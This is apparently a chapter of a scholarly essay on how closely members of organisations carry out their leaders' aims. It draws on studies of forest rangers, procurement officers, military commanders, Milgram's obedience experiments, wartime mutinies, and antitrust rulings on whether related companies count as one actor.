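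Ouchi thought that prices allowed control with little administration. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 employees, while the warehouses had about 1,400. Competing bids do save purchasing officers from having to work out whether each supplier is efficient. But these figures don't show that measuring results requires fewer managers. The warehouses needed many workers to move parts, however they were supervised, and managers made up about 11 per cent of their staff, compared with 14 per cent (three of 22) in purchasing.

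Some work is hard to observe and measure. When several people treat the same hospital patient, it is nearly impossible to say how much each contributed. Ouchi pointed out that long training teaches doctors and nurses values as well as skills. He called an organisation that works this way a "clan", and thought the warehouse used some of the same method. If its manager promoted only workers who were deeply committed to the firm's objectives, he would not have to watch his foremen so closely.

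### How forest rangers came to decide alike

In the 1950s, the United States Forest Service depended on rangers who each ran a district of national forest, often far from their superiors. Herbert Kaufman studied five of them in different parts of the country for his book *The Forest Ranger* (1960). Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* lists several reasons to expect rangers to act independently: communication was difficult, they dealt constantly with local businesses that wanted to exploit the forest, and they had preferences of their own. Even so, the service remained strongly unified.

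Kaufman found that the service had made many of the rangers' decisions in advance, by trying to anticipate what might come up in the field and setting out what to do in each kind of case. If a rancher asked to graze two hundred cattle in a valley, the ranger had to decide which category the request fell into and then follow the prescribed steps. He also needed his superiors' approval for some decisions before they took effect.

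A ranger could still ignore the manual, so the service made this hard to hide. Rangers sent in reports, kept official diaries and received visits from inspectors. Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, which also brought irregularities to his superiors' attention. The service moved rangers between districts, so they had less time to become attached to local interests.

Kaufman thought that inspection alone could not explain the uniformity. Rangers needed both the will and the skill to carry out their superiors' decisions, so the service hired men who seemed likely to fit in, nearly all of them trained foresters. It also gave them further training and encouraged them to identify with the service. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. A ranger who had absorbed the service's outlook could work out an answer for himself and still reach the one his superiors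 would have given.

Kaufman's evidence is detailed but narrow. He observed five rangers in one agency and did not compare it with a similar agency that lacked the diaries, transfers or training. The service also used all these methods at once, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, compared the Forest Service that Kaufman described with today's Forest Service and with India's forest departments. Their structures are similar, but Fleischman found poorer outcomes in the latter two. He argued that Kaufman had left out politics, including how far the public agreed on what the forests were for and how much corruption there was. In his account, coalitions around an agency try to shape what its field officials do, and so get results they could not get by changing the law alone.

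Kaufman replied in *Let's Look Again* that he had deliberately limited his goal to analysing how the organisation influences the behaviour of people at its lowest level. This is a fair reply to some of the criticism, because a poor outcome doesn't prove poor compliance, and rangers can ruin a forest by following a bad policy exactly. But if local coalitions change how officials carry out a policy, they affect compliance too, and a researcher who studies only the agency could miss why compliance changed.

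### Do officials need watching?

Diaries and inspections would be unnecessary if officials wanted to do the job anyway. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, John Brehm and Scott Gates (1997) studied American federal employees, police officers and social workers. They defined shirking as putting in too little effort and sabotage as working against the agency's goals. Calvo and Wellisz's model of random checks suggests that supervision should strongly affect both.

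They found that most officials worked, mainly because they cared about the task itself and about what their colleagues thought of them. These motives mattered more than anything their supervisors did. It makes sense that supervision had less influence, since a police sergeant responsible for eight officers on night patrol sees very little of what each one does. It is also usually hard to sack a public employee for working slowly, so random checks carry little threat.

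This kind of evidence can understate supervisors' influence. If sergeants spend most of their time with the officers who work least, close supervision will tend to be correlated with poor work even where it improves that work. Superiors also influence subordinates by choosing whom to hire. An agency that recruits people who want to help poor families may need few inspectors, but its staff are enthusiastic partly because of how it hired them.

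Brehm and Gates's findings suggest that recruitment and training did more than diaries to make Forest Service rangers follow the leadership's direction. This is uncertain because the methods may have worked together. For example, a ranger who believed in the service might have kept an honest diary because he respected the people who would read it.

Their findings also complicate the idea that members are extensions of the head. A social worker who visits a family because she cares about its children would keep visiting even if her director lost interest in them. That is good for the children, but it means she isn't tracking the director's aims.

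### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced that it would create 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, mainly for long-term unemployed people from racial minorities. It had $23 million to spend. The main project was an aircraft maintenance hangar, which the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, would build and lease to World Airways, a private airline. In return, the airline would hire and train unemployed people.

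Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky describe this project in *Implementation* (1973). The money was available, local people seemed to support the plan, and there was little open conflict, but hardly anything happened for years. The Port asked for almost $5 million more in 1968 to cover rising costs, and the EDA refused the following year. Another federal department vetoed the training plan after nearly two years of reviews. The airline withdrew its hiring plan and offered one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The hangar's architects did not get their contracts until 1971. The project created at most about a hundred jobs, few of which went to the people it was meant to help.

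According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), Pressman and Wildavsky found that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve, and people had to keep agreements after making them. Pressman and Wildavsky counted thirty points at which the programme needed a decision to continue, and seventy separate agreements that these decisions required.

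They then worked out how likely the programme was to get through all seventy agreements if every participant was fairly cooperative. If the agreements are independent, their chances multiply, much as the fractions do in Williamson's hierarchy, except that a single refusal stops the whole programme. The last column of the table also assumes that the agency can ask each participant up to three times, with the same chance of success each time.

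| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all seventy, asking once | Chance of all seventy, asking up to three times |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 57% |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 | 93% |
| 95% | 3% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | over 99.9% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. Alexander (1989) made this objection in *Improbable Implementation*, and added that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of programme. He noted that Elinor Bowen had already relaxed the assumption that the agreements are independent. An official who sees that everyone else has approved a project will probably be readier to approve it, and one official may grant ten approvals at a single meeting. But someone who has refused once for a good reason may well refuse again, so the last column is probably too optimistic.

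Persistence also takes time. If each round of asking takes two months, a project that needs thirty consecutive rounds will take five years, even if everyone eventually agrees. Delay hurt the Oakland project more than the table shows, because the table covers only whether people agree in the end.

Oakland is weaker evidence about hierarchies than it might seem. The EDA had no right to give orders to the airline, the Port or the state of California, so their reluctance was not disobedience. The federal departments did have a common superior in the president, but a training scheme for a few hundred workers was far too small to reach him. It can be misleading to say that the United States government wanted 3,000 jobs in Oakland, because the goal belonged to one office, which needed the consent of people who had not committed to it.

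### Letting officials buy without the auditors

Most of this evidence comes from observing organisations as they are, so it is hard to tell what would happen if the lower levels had more or less freedom. A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, deliberately changed how much freedom procurement officers had. These officers buy everyday supplies for public offices, and government auditors have to approve the spending. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with the provincial government and about 600 officers in 26 districts.

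The researchers gave some officers, chosen at random, more autonomy. These officers could spend more cash without prior approval, and auditors could demand only a fixed list of documents from them. A second group could earn a bonus for getting good value, a third got both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the rest carried on as before. The researchers could then compare the prices each group paid for similar goods.

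Autonomy on its own reduced prices by about 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. Its effect was stronger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average but helped where the auditor did not cause delays.

This pattern makes sense if either the officer or the auditor can cause waste. Suppose a supplier sells printer paper for £3 a packet but adds 50p when he expects to wait nine months for payment. More autonomy can help the officer avoid the extra 50p, but a bonus can't, because the auditor causes the delay. If the auditor approves payments promptly and the officer doesn't bother to look for cheaper paper, more autonomy changes little, whereas a bonus gives him a reason to shop around.

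The province appointed the auditors to make the officers do what it wanted, but the auditors were subordinates too, and some did their job in a way that cost the province money. The results are less relevant to larger contracts. Packets of paper are easy to compare, but an officer buying a bridge has more chances to cheat, so auditors may be worth their cost there.

Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied Nigeria's civil service using engineers' independent assessments of about 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy tended to complete more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring tended to complete fewer. Nobody assigned these practices at random, so some organisations may have started monitoring their staff because projects were already going badly.

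Incentives can also have less effect when only one level receives them. *The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Sierra Leone's public health programme, where community health workers visit households and supervisors train and advise them. The programme offered a payment for each visit and gave it all to the worker, all to the supervisor, or half to each. Splitting the payment led to 61 per cent more visits than giving it all to one of them.

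This seems to be because the two people's efforts depend on each other. Good advice helps a worker get more out of each hour, but it is useless to one who stays at home. The worker and the supervisor could in theory have shared the money privately, whoever received it, but such arrangements are hard to make and enforce. So the loss between two levels depends on more than the lower level, although a model that represents it as a fraction might suggest otherwise.

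### When the top wants something new

Most of these studies looked at organisations whose leaders' goals had changed little. When a leader's goals do change, how easily members can follow depends partly on what made them comply before.

An organisation that relies on shared aims may be slow to change. Kaufman warned that a service so good at producing conformity might struggle to take in new ideas. Between 1960 and 1980 Congress passed a series of environmental laws, and rangers had to let the public comment on and review their decisions. In Kaufman's day about nine in ten rangers were white male foresters, but more recently only 40 per cent had trained as foresters and over 30 per cent were women. If rangers act as they do partly because of who they are, a new policy may take hold only as new rangers replace old ones, which can take most of a career.

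A company that relies on counted results can change direction faster. The heater company could pay its engineers per installation this month and per completed safety check next month, provided it could count the checks. It would have much more trouble getting them to be patient with elderly customers, because patience doesn't appear in any daily record. For that, it would need engineers who were already patient, or a boss who explained why patience mattered.

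Members acted most closely in line with their leaders' wishes when they already shared the leaders' aims or when the leaders could express those aims as a number. When their conduct diverged from those wishes, the cause was often in the middle of the organisation or outside it. At Sull's companies, knowledge of the strategy fell most sharply one level below the top. In Punjab, auditors' delays raised the price of supplies, and in Oakland a federal department vetoed the training that the jobs depended on. Adding another layer of inspectors may therefore make such problems worse, unless the inspectors share the leaders' aims.

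## How closely soldiers follow their commanders

Forest rangers and procurement officers who disregard an instruction risk little more than their jobs. Soldiers face far stronger pressure both to obey and to disobey. They can't hand in their notice, and an army can imprison them for refusing an order or, in some wars, shoot them. The British army executed 346 of its own men during and just after the First World War, most of them for desertion. But obeying may also get a soldier killed, which gives him a stronger reason to disobey than any joiner or sales director has.

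Armies are an especially hard test of the idea that an organisation can act as an extension of its leader. Simon's worker accepts a range of tasks he doesn't much mind, but a soldier must also accept tasks he may dread, and his superiors often can't see whether he is carrying them out.

### When the plan no longer fits

Even an officer who wants to obey may not know how once the plan has gone wrong. Suppose a general orders a company to hold a bridge so that the rest of the division can cross the river. An hour later the enemy blows up the bridge. The company could stay where it is, as the order literally requires, or move to a nearby ford where the division will probably try to cross next. To choose, its commander needs to know why the general wanted the bridge held.

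Armies try to supply that knowledge through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The US Army put the term into its main field manual in 1982, and by 1993 it expected officers two levels below the commander to understand the statement. Writing a good one seems to be difficult. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words. At a training centre in California, one brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly told each battalion which ground to take or block. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander gave a probably more useful answer, that another unit would not get through if the battalion got this wrong.

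*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) discusses how commanders convey their intentions. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, had already tested this on four American battalions: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

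Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described what he would expect each company to do, the company commanders explained what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the answers matched.

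| What the company commander proposed | Episodes |
|---|---|
| What the battalion commander expected, for good reasons | 11 |
| What the battalion commander expected, but only because he had misread the information | 3 |
| Something substantially different, which the battalion commander accepted anyway | 3 |
| Something the battalion commander rejected | 15 |

The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53 per cent. Without the lucky and the generous matches, the figure falls to 11, or 34 per cent. Excluding the lucky ones seems right if the question is whether company commanders track what their superior wants, because those commanders might well have given the same answer if their superior had wanted something else. Excluding the generous ones is more debatable, since a commander who wants subordinates to choose their own methods should presumably accept a different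 route to the same end.

The company commanders who succeeded first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were, then went back to the statement of intent and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Most of those who failed didn't refer to the statement. Some would not act until they had more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission even when something unexpected nearby had put the whole operation at risk. One proposed moving his unit when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side. In a few cases the two officers disagreed about the meaning of a standard term such as "delay".

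Shattuck's sample of sixteen officers is small, and each officer appears twice. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, a result of 34 per cent would be compatible with a true rate between about 20 and 50 per cent. It would also help to know how often two battalion commanders would agree about the same situation, since company commanders can hardly be expected to agree with their battalion commander more often than that. Shattuck tested only situations in which the plan no longer gave guidance, so his figures can't be used as an estimate of Williamson's fraction, which also covers ordinary orders.

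The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. Two other studies suggest that talking about reasons may help more than time does. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, distinguish the words of an order from its implicit intent, the expectations and limits a leader leaves unspoken. They designed a folding card that prompts a company commander to invent a scenario, ask his platoon leaders "what if" questions and discuss the reasons for their answers. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, teams' understanding of their commander's intent was more alike after two hours. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used a simulated law enforcement task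 and found support for the idea that people read a leader's intent more accurately when the leader's values are explicit.

### Giving up control of the method

Commander's intent is part of mission command, a style of leadership in which superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. *Comprehension or Confusion* (Coleman, 1991) draws on the military historian Martin van Creveld's idea that no system of command removes uncertainty from a battle, and that systems differ in which ranks have to deal with it. If a general decides everything, he has to wait for information to reach him, and the front has to wait for his decision. Delegating lets officers at the front act at once, but the general has to accept knowing less. Van Creveld thought delegation worked only if officers thought alike, acted reliably and had complete confidence in one another.

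Prussia developed mission command in the nineteenth century. David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces it to an order of December 1858, in which the prince regent complained that superiors who intervened too early took away the joy of service and stopped officers from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, liked to tell a story in which a staff officer calmly carried out an order and a general then told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Prussia also had a practical reason to delegate. According to Coleman, chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke used the new railways to spread his forces so widely that he could no longer control them directly.

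Some Prussian officers wanted binding formations for everyone because they feared that infantry attacks would fall apart if each captain improvised. The 1888 field manual settled official policy in favour of independence, though the argument went on for years.

Stahel reports research by the historian Marco Sigg, who found that junior leaders in three German divisions of the Second World War showed little independence. Superiors could direct them closely by radio or by leading from the front. A training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive, so this may understate how independently junior leaders acted in an advance. Generals, by contrast, regularly went well beyond their orders out of ambition or rivalry, and some did as they pleased while claiming to follow a general instruction "to destroy the enemy". Unlike many executives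 just below the top in Sull's companies, who did not know the priorities, these generals usually knew what their superiors wanted and did something else.

The Americans who borrowed the idea were more cautious at first. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, found that the US Army wrote the commander's intentions into its doctrine as early as 1905. But Eben Swift, the officer who did most to introduce them, argued in 1906 that only the staff needed to know what the commander planned to do next. Staff officers at key points on the battlefield would then give orders in the commander's name as the situation changed. Swift hoped to keep control this way, which is easier than explaining the commander's plans to everybody.

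Moshe Dayan, Israel's chief of staff in the Sinai campaign of 1956, accepted the drawbacks of delegation. He boasted that he could point a commander to the Suez Canal on a map, give him 48 hours to reach it and tell him not to ask for more men or vehicles on the way. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that his army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless, with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand.

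The best-known misadventure happened at the Mitla Pass. Ariel Sharon's paratroopers had orders not to capture the pass, but Sharon sent a force in and called it a patrol. Thirty-eight Israelis died there, more than a fifth of the 172 Israeli deaths Time magazine counted for the whole war. In his diary, Dayan objected more to the word "patrol" than to the battle. He regretted that his officers had not trusted him enough to defy him openly. That kind of trust is close to the mutual confidence that van Creveld considered essential.

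Delegation didn't cause everything that went wrong. Israeli gunners destroyed eight of their own tanks in five minutes, but the tanks were unmarked, and Time attributes much of the confusion to a hurried mobilisation. The army still overran most of Sinai in about a hundred hours. Dayan's officers ignored several of his instructions, but nearly all of them were trying to reach the canal, which was what he most wanted.

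### Obeying someone in the room

A subordinate who understands an order may still not carry it out when his superior is elsewhere. The best-known evidence on this comes from civilians. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what they thought was a study of learning. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner", who was an actor, and was told to give him a stronger electric shock for each mistake, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. An experimenter told the volunteer to continue whenever he hesitated.

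*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 participants in total. Overall, 43.6 per cent of them continued to 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 40 | 25 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 40 | 9 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 40 | 15 |
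| Two experimenters give conflicting instructions | 20 | 4 |
| Two fellow volunteers, really actors, refuse to go on | 40 | 4 |
| Another person works the switches | 40 | 37 |
| Volunteer chooses the level himself | 40 | 1 |

When volunteers in Milgram's experiments chose the shock level themselves, only one in forty gave the highest shock. The 25 who gave it with the experimenter beside them were therefore presumably following him and not their own inclinations. When he gave his orders by telephone, the number fell to nine. Milgram reported that some volunteers told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. A superior who relied on such reports would have overestimated his control.

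Social Science Space (2014) reports that, across Milgram's experiments combined, people obeyed most when authorities gave concrete directions, agreed with one another and stayed close. Obedience was no higher when the experimenter was a more legitimate authority. Milgram made up new versions as he went along, and most had only twenty or forty participants, so comparisons between any two of them are rough. But Medical Xpress (2024) describes a later experiment in which Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four conditions, and people again obeyed more when the authority was near.

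Critics doubt that the volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments believed the shocks were real. PsyPost (2019) reports that in recordings of 91 conversations straight after the experiment, most of the obedient volunteers said they had carried on because they thought the learner wasn't being harmed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) adds that Milgram seems to have adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance.

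These criticisms weaken the claim that most people will do terrible things on command. They explain less well why similar volunteers obeyed much less when the orders came by telephone, since people in both versions heard the same cries. Disbelief also can't fully explain obedience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) describes experiments with real shocks, in which only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused. Those shocks were much milder than those on Milgram's labels, which made it easier to comply.

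Soldiers could be more or less obedient than the volunteers in the laboratory. The experimenter could not punish a volunteer who refused, whereas a soldier's superior can punish him afterwards. But soldiers may be in danger themselves, as the volunteers never were, and this could make them less willing to obey. The version in which the volunteer helped while someone else worked the switches may be the closest to military life, because most members of an army supply, plan for or transport the people who fire. The law has its own rules for deciding which of them are responsible for the result.

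### Quiet sectors on the Western Front

During the First World War, soldiers on both sides often found ways to avoid killing each other while appearing to fight. The sociologist Tony Ashworth collected examples from diaries, letters and veterans' memories for his book *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). In his examples, neither side attacked the other during breakfast. Gunners shelled the same place at the same time every day, so everyone knew when to keep clear, and patrols that met between the lines ignored each other. Ashworth estimated that such arrangements held during roughly a third of British divisions' spells in the trenches.

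Headquarters found informal truces between opposing trenches hard to detect because the guns still fired and the patrols still went out. British generals responded by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fake a patrol, but they could not convincingly fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Raids also provoked revenge, which destroyed the trust that had kept a sector quiet.

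In a quiet sector, the infantry on both sides of no man's land acted together to survive the week, an aim that both sets of generals opposed. They were hardly a group agent, since they had no way to agree on a response to anything new, and a more aggressive battalion could end the arrangement on the day it took over. Both armies still functioned, and when a major offensive began, the same men usually climbed out of their trenches and attacked. They followed their generals' intentions closely in large operations, where everyone could see who had stayed behind, and much less closely in the daily harassment that was supposed to wear the enemy down.

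The American military writer S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War, and often only 15 per cent, fired their weapons in a typical action. He said the figure came from group interviews after battles. But in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign in Marshall's notebooks that he had collected such figures, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking who had fired, so the number is probably a guess.

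### The French mutinies of 1917

In April 1917 General Robert Nivelle, the French commander-in-chief, launched an offensive that he had promised would break the German line within two days. About 30,000 French soldiers died in the first ten days, and the line held. Over the following weeks, soldiers in roughly half of the army's divisions refused to attack. Some sang revolutionary songs or demanded peace, and many wanted leave and better food. But most stayed polite to their officers, and the front-line trenches remained manned.

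In *Between Mutiny and Obedience* (1994), the historian Leonard Smith followed one French division through the First World War. He argued that its soldiers had long judged for themselves how much an attack could achieve and how many lives it was worth, and that in the mutinies of 1917 they did so openly. Barnard held that an order has authority only when its recipient accepts it. This is usually hard to observe, because people accept most orders without thinking. In 1917, thousands of soldiers stopped accepting orders to attack but kept obeying the rest.

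The mutiny was also the kind of moment that the Hobbesian reply to Hume allowed for, when enough guards change their minds together. Each regiment refused on its own, without a central committee leading the mutineers, and news of one refusal made the next less dangerous.

Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, treated the refusals partly as a crime and partly as information. Courts martial passed more than 500 death sentences, of which the army carried out fewer than fifty. He also improved leave and food, and he put off large offensives in favour of small attacks with heavy artillery support. By the autumn the French army was again acting as one under its commander, but only because he had changed his aims to ones his soldiers would carry out. Anyone who compared only orders and behaviour in October 1917 would have found that they matched closely, and could easily have missed that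 the commander had adapted to his soldiers.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group was a Russian private military company that fought in Ukraine under its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defence ministry told such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On the night of 23 June he sent his men from Ukraine into Russia. They occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. On the evening of 24 June, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal, Prigozhin told his men to turn round, and they did.

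The second order is better evidence of tracking than the first. Men who marched because they hated the defence ministry, or because everyone else in the lorry was going, had as much reason to continue on Saturday evening as they'd had that morning, yet the column changed direction within hours of their leader changing his mind.

The Russian state had much less control over its own forces that day. President Vladimir Putin called Wagner's march on Moscow treason on television in the morning, yet few ground troops tried to stop the column, and many soldiers and police seem to have waited to see who would win. Putin later said that the state had paid Wagner's fighters more than 86 billion roubles in the previous year, but they followed their own leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin.

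So Wagner acted as one agent, pursuing Prigozhin's aims. It is less clear whether it had any aims of its own. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and the defence ministry took over many of his men and much of his business in Africa. That fits the view that the company was an extension of him, although a state that had set out to break it up could probably have done the same to a more independent organisation.

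### Why units hold together

Fear of punishment can't explain why soldiers fight on when their officers are dead or out of touch. In an influential paper, *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded, largely from interviews with German prisoners, that most German soldiers kept fighting because of the small group they lived with, a squad or platoon that fed them, protected them and cared what they did. Convinced Nazis, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the men, strengthened these groups, but political beliefs mattered little to the rest. Deserters were often men who had never fitted into their group.

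If that is right, a division of 15,000 men holds together through more than a thousand separate loyalties, none of them to the general. These loyalties are a weak basis for tracking, because a man who won't let his friends down will join them in a truce or a mutiny as well as in an advance.

Omer Bartov challenged the explanation in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He argued that units on the Eastern Front lost men so fast that small groups could not have lasted, yet the army went on fighting for years. Stahel mentions that the 20th Panzer Division reported losing half the officers of its infantry brigades only five weeks after the invasion of the Soviet Union began. Bartov thought that Nazi ideology and savage discipline had replaced comradeship. German military courts had 48 soldiers executed in the First World War and, by his estimate, between 13,000 and 15,000 in the Second.

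Neither side has clearly won this argument. Christoph Rass's later study of a single infantry division found that the army tried to send recovered wounded men back to their old units, which would have kept more groups together than Bartov supposed. Prisoners also had good reason to tell Allied interviewers in 1944 that they had fought for their friends and not for Hitler. Soldiers' motives matter here because a soldier who shares the head's beliefs will try to act on them in situations nobody foresaw, whereas one who fears execution has a reason to do only what others can check.

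### Armies that treat their soldiers unequally

In *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall looks for the source of soldiers' loyalty in how the state treated their ethnic groups before the war. He and his team assembled data on 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. For each army, Lyall multiplied every ethnic group's share of the soldiers by 0 if the state treated the group as full members of the community, 0.5 if it discriminated against them, and 1 if it had used violence against them. The sum is the army's inequality score.

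Suppose 60 per cent of a division's soldiers come from a favoured majority, 30 per cent from a group that can't hold public office, and 10 per cent from a group whose villages the state has burned. The second group has a weight of 0.5 and the third a weight of 1, so the score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.25. An army made up entirely of equals would score 0.

Armies with higher scores lost more soldiers for each enemy they killed, and more often suffered mass desertion, which Lyall defined as the loss of at least a tenth of the force. They were also more likely to station units behind the front to shoot soldiers who ran away. Commanders who distrusted some of their soldiers tended to keep them under tight control, which denied them the independence that mission command depends on.

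States that repress some of their people may have other faults that lose battles, such as corrupt officers. Lyall tried to allow for this with statistical controls and by comparing pairs of similar armies, but estimates of who served in a nineteenth-century army and how the state treated them are bound to be rough. His desertion figures can also understate how many soldiers wanted to leave, because an army that shoots everyone who runs may record few deserters.

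Mass desertion can have causes other than inequality between ethnic groups, as the war in Ukraine shows. Between the Russian invasion of 2022 and the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors opened about 290,000 cases, roughly 235,000 for absence without leave and 54,000 for desertion. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent. Russia publishes no comparable totals, so these figures can't show which army has the bigger problem.

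The number of absence cases overstates how many soldiers the army has lost, because one person can go absent twice and many return. Most mobilised Ukrainians have no fixed date of discharge, so exhaustion probably explains many of the absences. Other soldiers have left a brigade whose commander they distrusted to join a different one, and since 2024 the law has let many first-time absentees come back without punishment. Soldiers who change brigades in this way have disobeyed their immediate commanders but are still fighting for what the commander-in-chief wants.

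## Who answers for what the organisation does, in law and in ethics

Third, the four views differ on who answers when an organisation does wrong or causes harm. Someone who sees the organisation as an extension of its head will hold the head responsible, because everyone else was carrying out her wishes. Someone who thinks the organisation is an agent in its own right can blame the organisation, perhaps along with some of the people in it. Someone who sees only people with separate aims can blame only particular people. A fictionalist will probably agree, but may still think it useful to fine the company.

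Answering for harm can mean deserving blame or just having to pay. If a heater injures a customer, the company that made it may owe her money even if nobody who worked on it was careless. As Gindis notes, a legal person need not be a responsible subject whose reason guides its actions. So courts can make a company pay without deciding whether it has a mind, even if Meckling and Jensen were right that a firm can no more be responsible than "a lump of coal". In some cases, though, courts have to decide whether an organisation is one actor or several, or whose thoughts count as the organisation's.

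### A parent company and its subsidiary

In 1972 the American company Copperweld bought Regal, a steel tubing maker that had been a division of Lear Siegler, and turned it into a separate company whose shares it wholly owned. David Grohne, who had run Regal, then founded a competitor and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier, Yoder. Copperweld wrote to Yoder that it would take any steps needed to protect its rights, and Yoder cancelled the order. Grohne's company opened nine months late and sued. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired to restrain trade, and awarded about $2.5 million, which American competition law triples.

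This verdict depended on Copperweld and Regal being two actors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, covers agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that restrains trade by itself breaks the Act only if it threatens to monopolise a market. The US Supreme Court explained that Congress was stricter about agreements because the market loses an independent decision-maker when two competitors agree to act as one. A price agreement between two managers of the same firm has no such effect, because the managers were never competing.

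In 1984 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act. It compared them to a team of horses "under the control of a single driver". The parent is the only shareholder, so the subsidiary's gains belong to the parent. The parent can also take full control whenever it likes, even if it normally leaves the subsidiary alone.

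The lower court had instead asked whether the two companies were separate enough to be sensibly treated as independent actors. The jury had therefore considered whether they had separate managers, offices, customers and bank accounts, and how freely Regal set its own policy. The Supreme Court objected that a company could avoid liability under such a rule just by turning its subsidiaries into divisions, as the drinks company Seagram had done after losing a similar case in 1951. Regal had worked in much the same way as a division and as a subsidiary, and the Court saw no reason to treat it more harshly as a subsidiary.

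The parent's power to step in is what Pettit calls arm's-length control, and it doesn't show that the subsidiary does what the parent wants. Regal's managers could have ignored head office for years and still counted as part of the same actor as the parent. This test seems reasonable in competition law, where the question is whether the market lost a competitor, but it is much easier to pass than the test for being an agent.

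### Thirty-two football teams

The National Football League consists of 32 separately owned American football teams. In 1963 the teams formed a company to license their names and logos, and for decades it let several manufacturers make hats with team logos. In December 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licences, and the company gave Reebok the sole right to make hats for all 32 teams for ten years. American Needle, which lost its licence, sued. Two lower courts accepted the league's argument that it was a single enterprise, at least in licensing, and so could not conspire with itself.

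In 2010 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the agreement joined together "independent centers of decisionmaking", whatever legal form the parties had chosen. To a hat maker, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are competing suppliers of logos. The teams shared most of the licensing company's revenue, but each considered its own profits as well as the company's when voting on licences. The Court pointed out that the members of every cartel have some interests in common. It didn't decide whether the exclusive licence was illegal, and sent the case back, where the league could argue that it was reasonable.

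*American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the case as the converse of the earlier ones, because what seemed to be a single entity contained many decision-makers. It is less clear how far the rule extends to other joint ventures. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government had suggested that partners should count as one actor if they had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their businesses, but the Court did not think it necessary to adopt that test.

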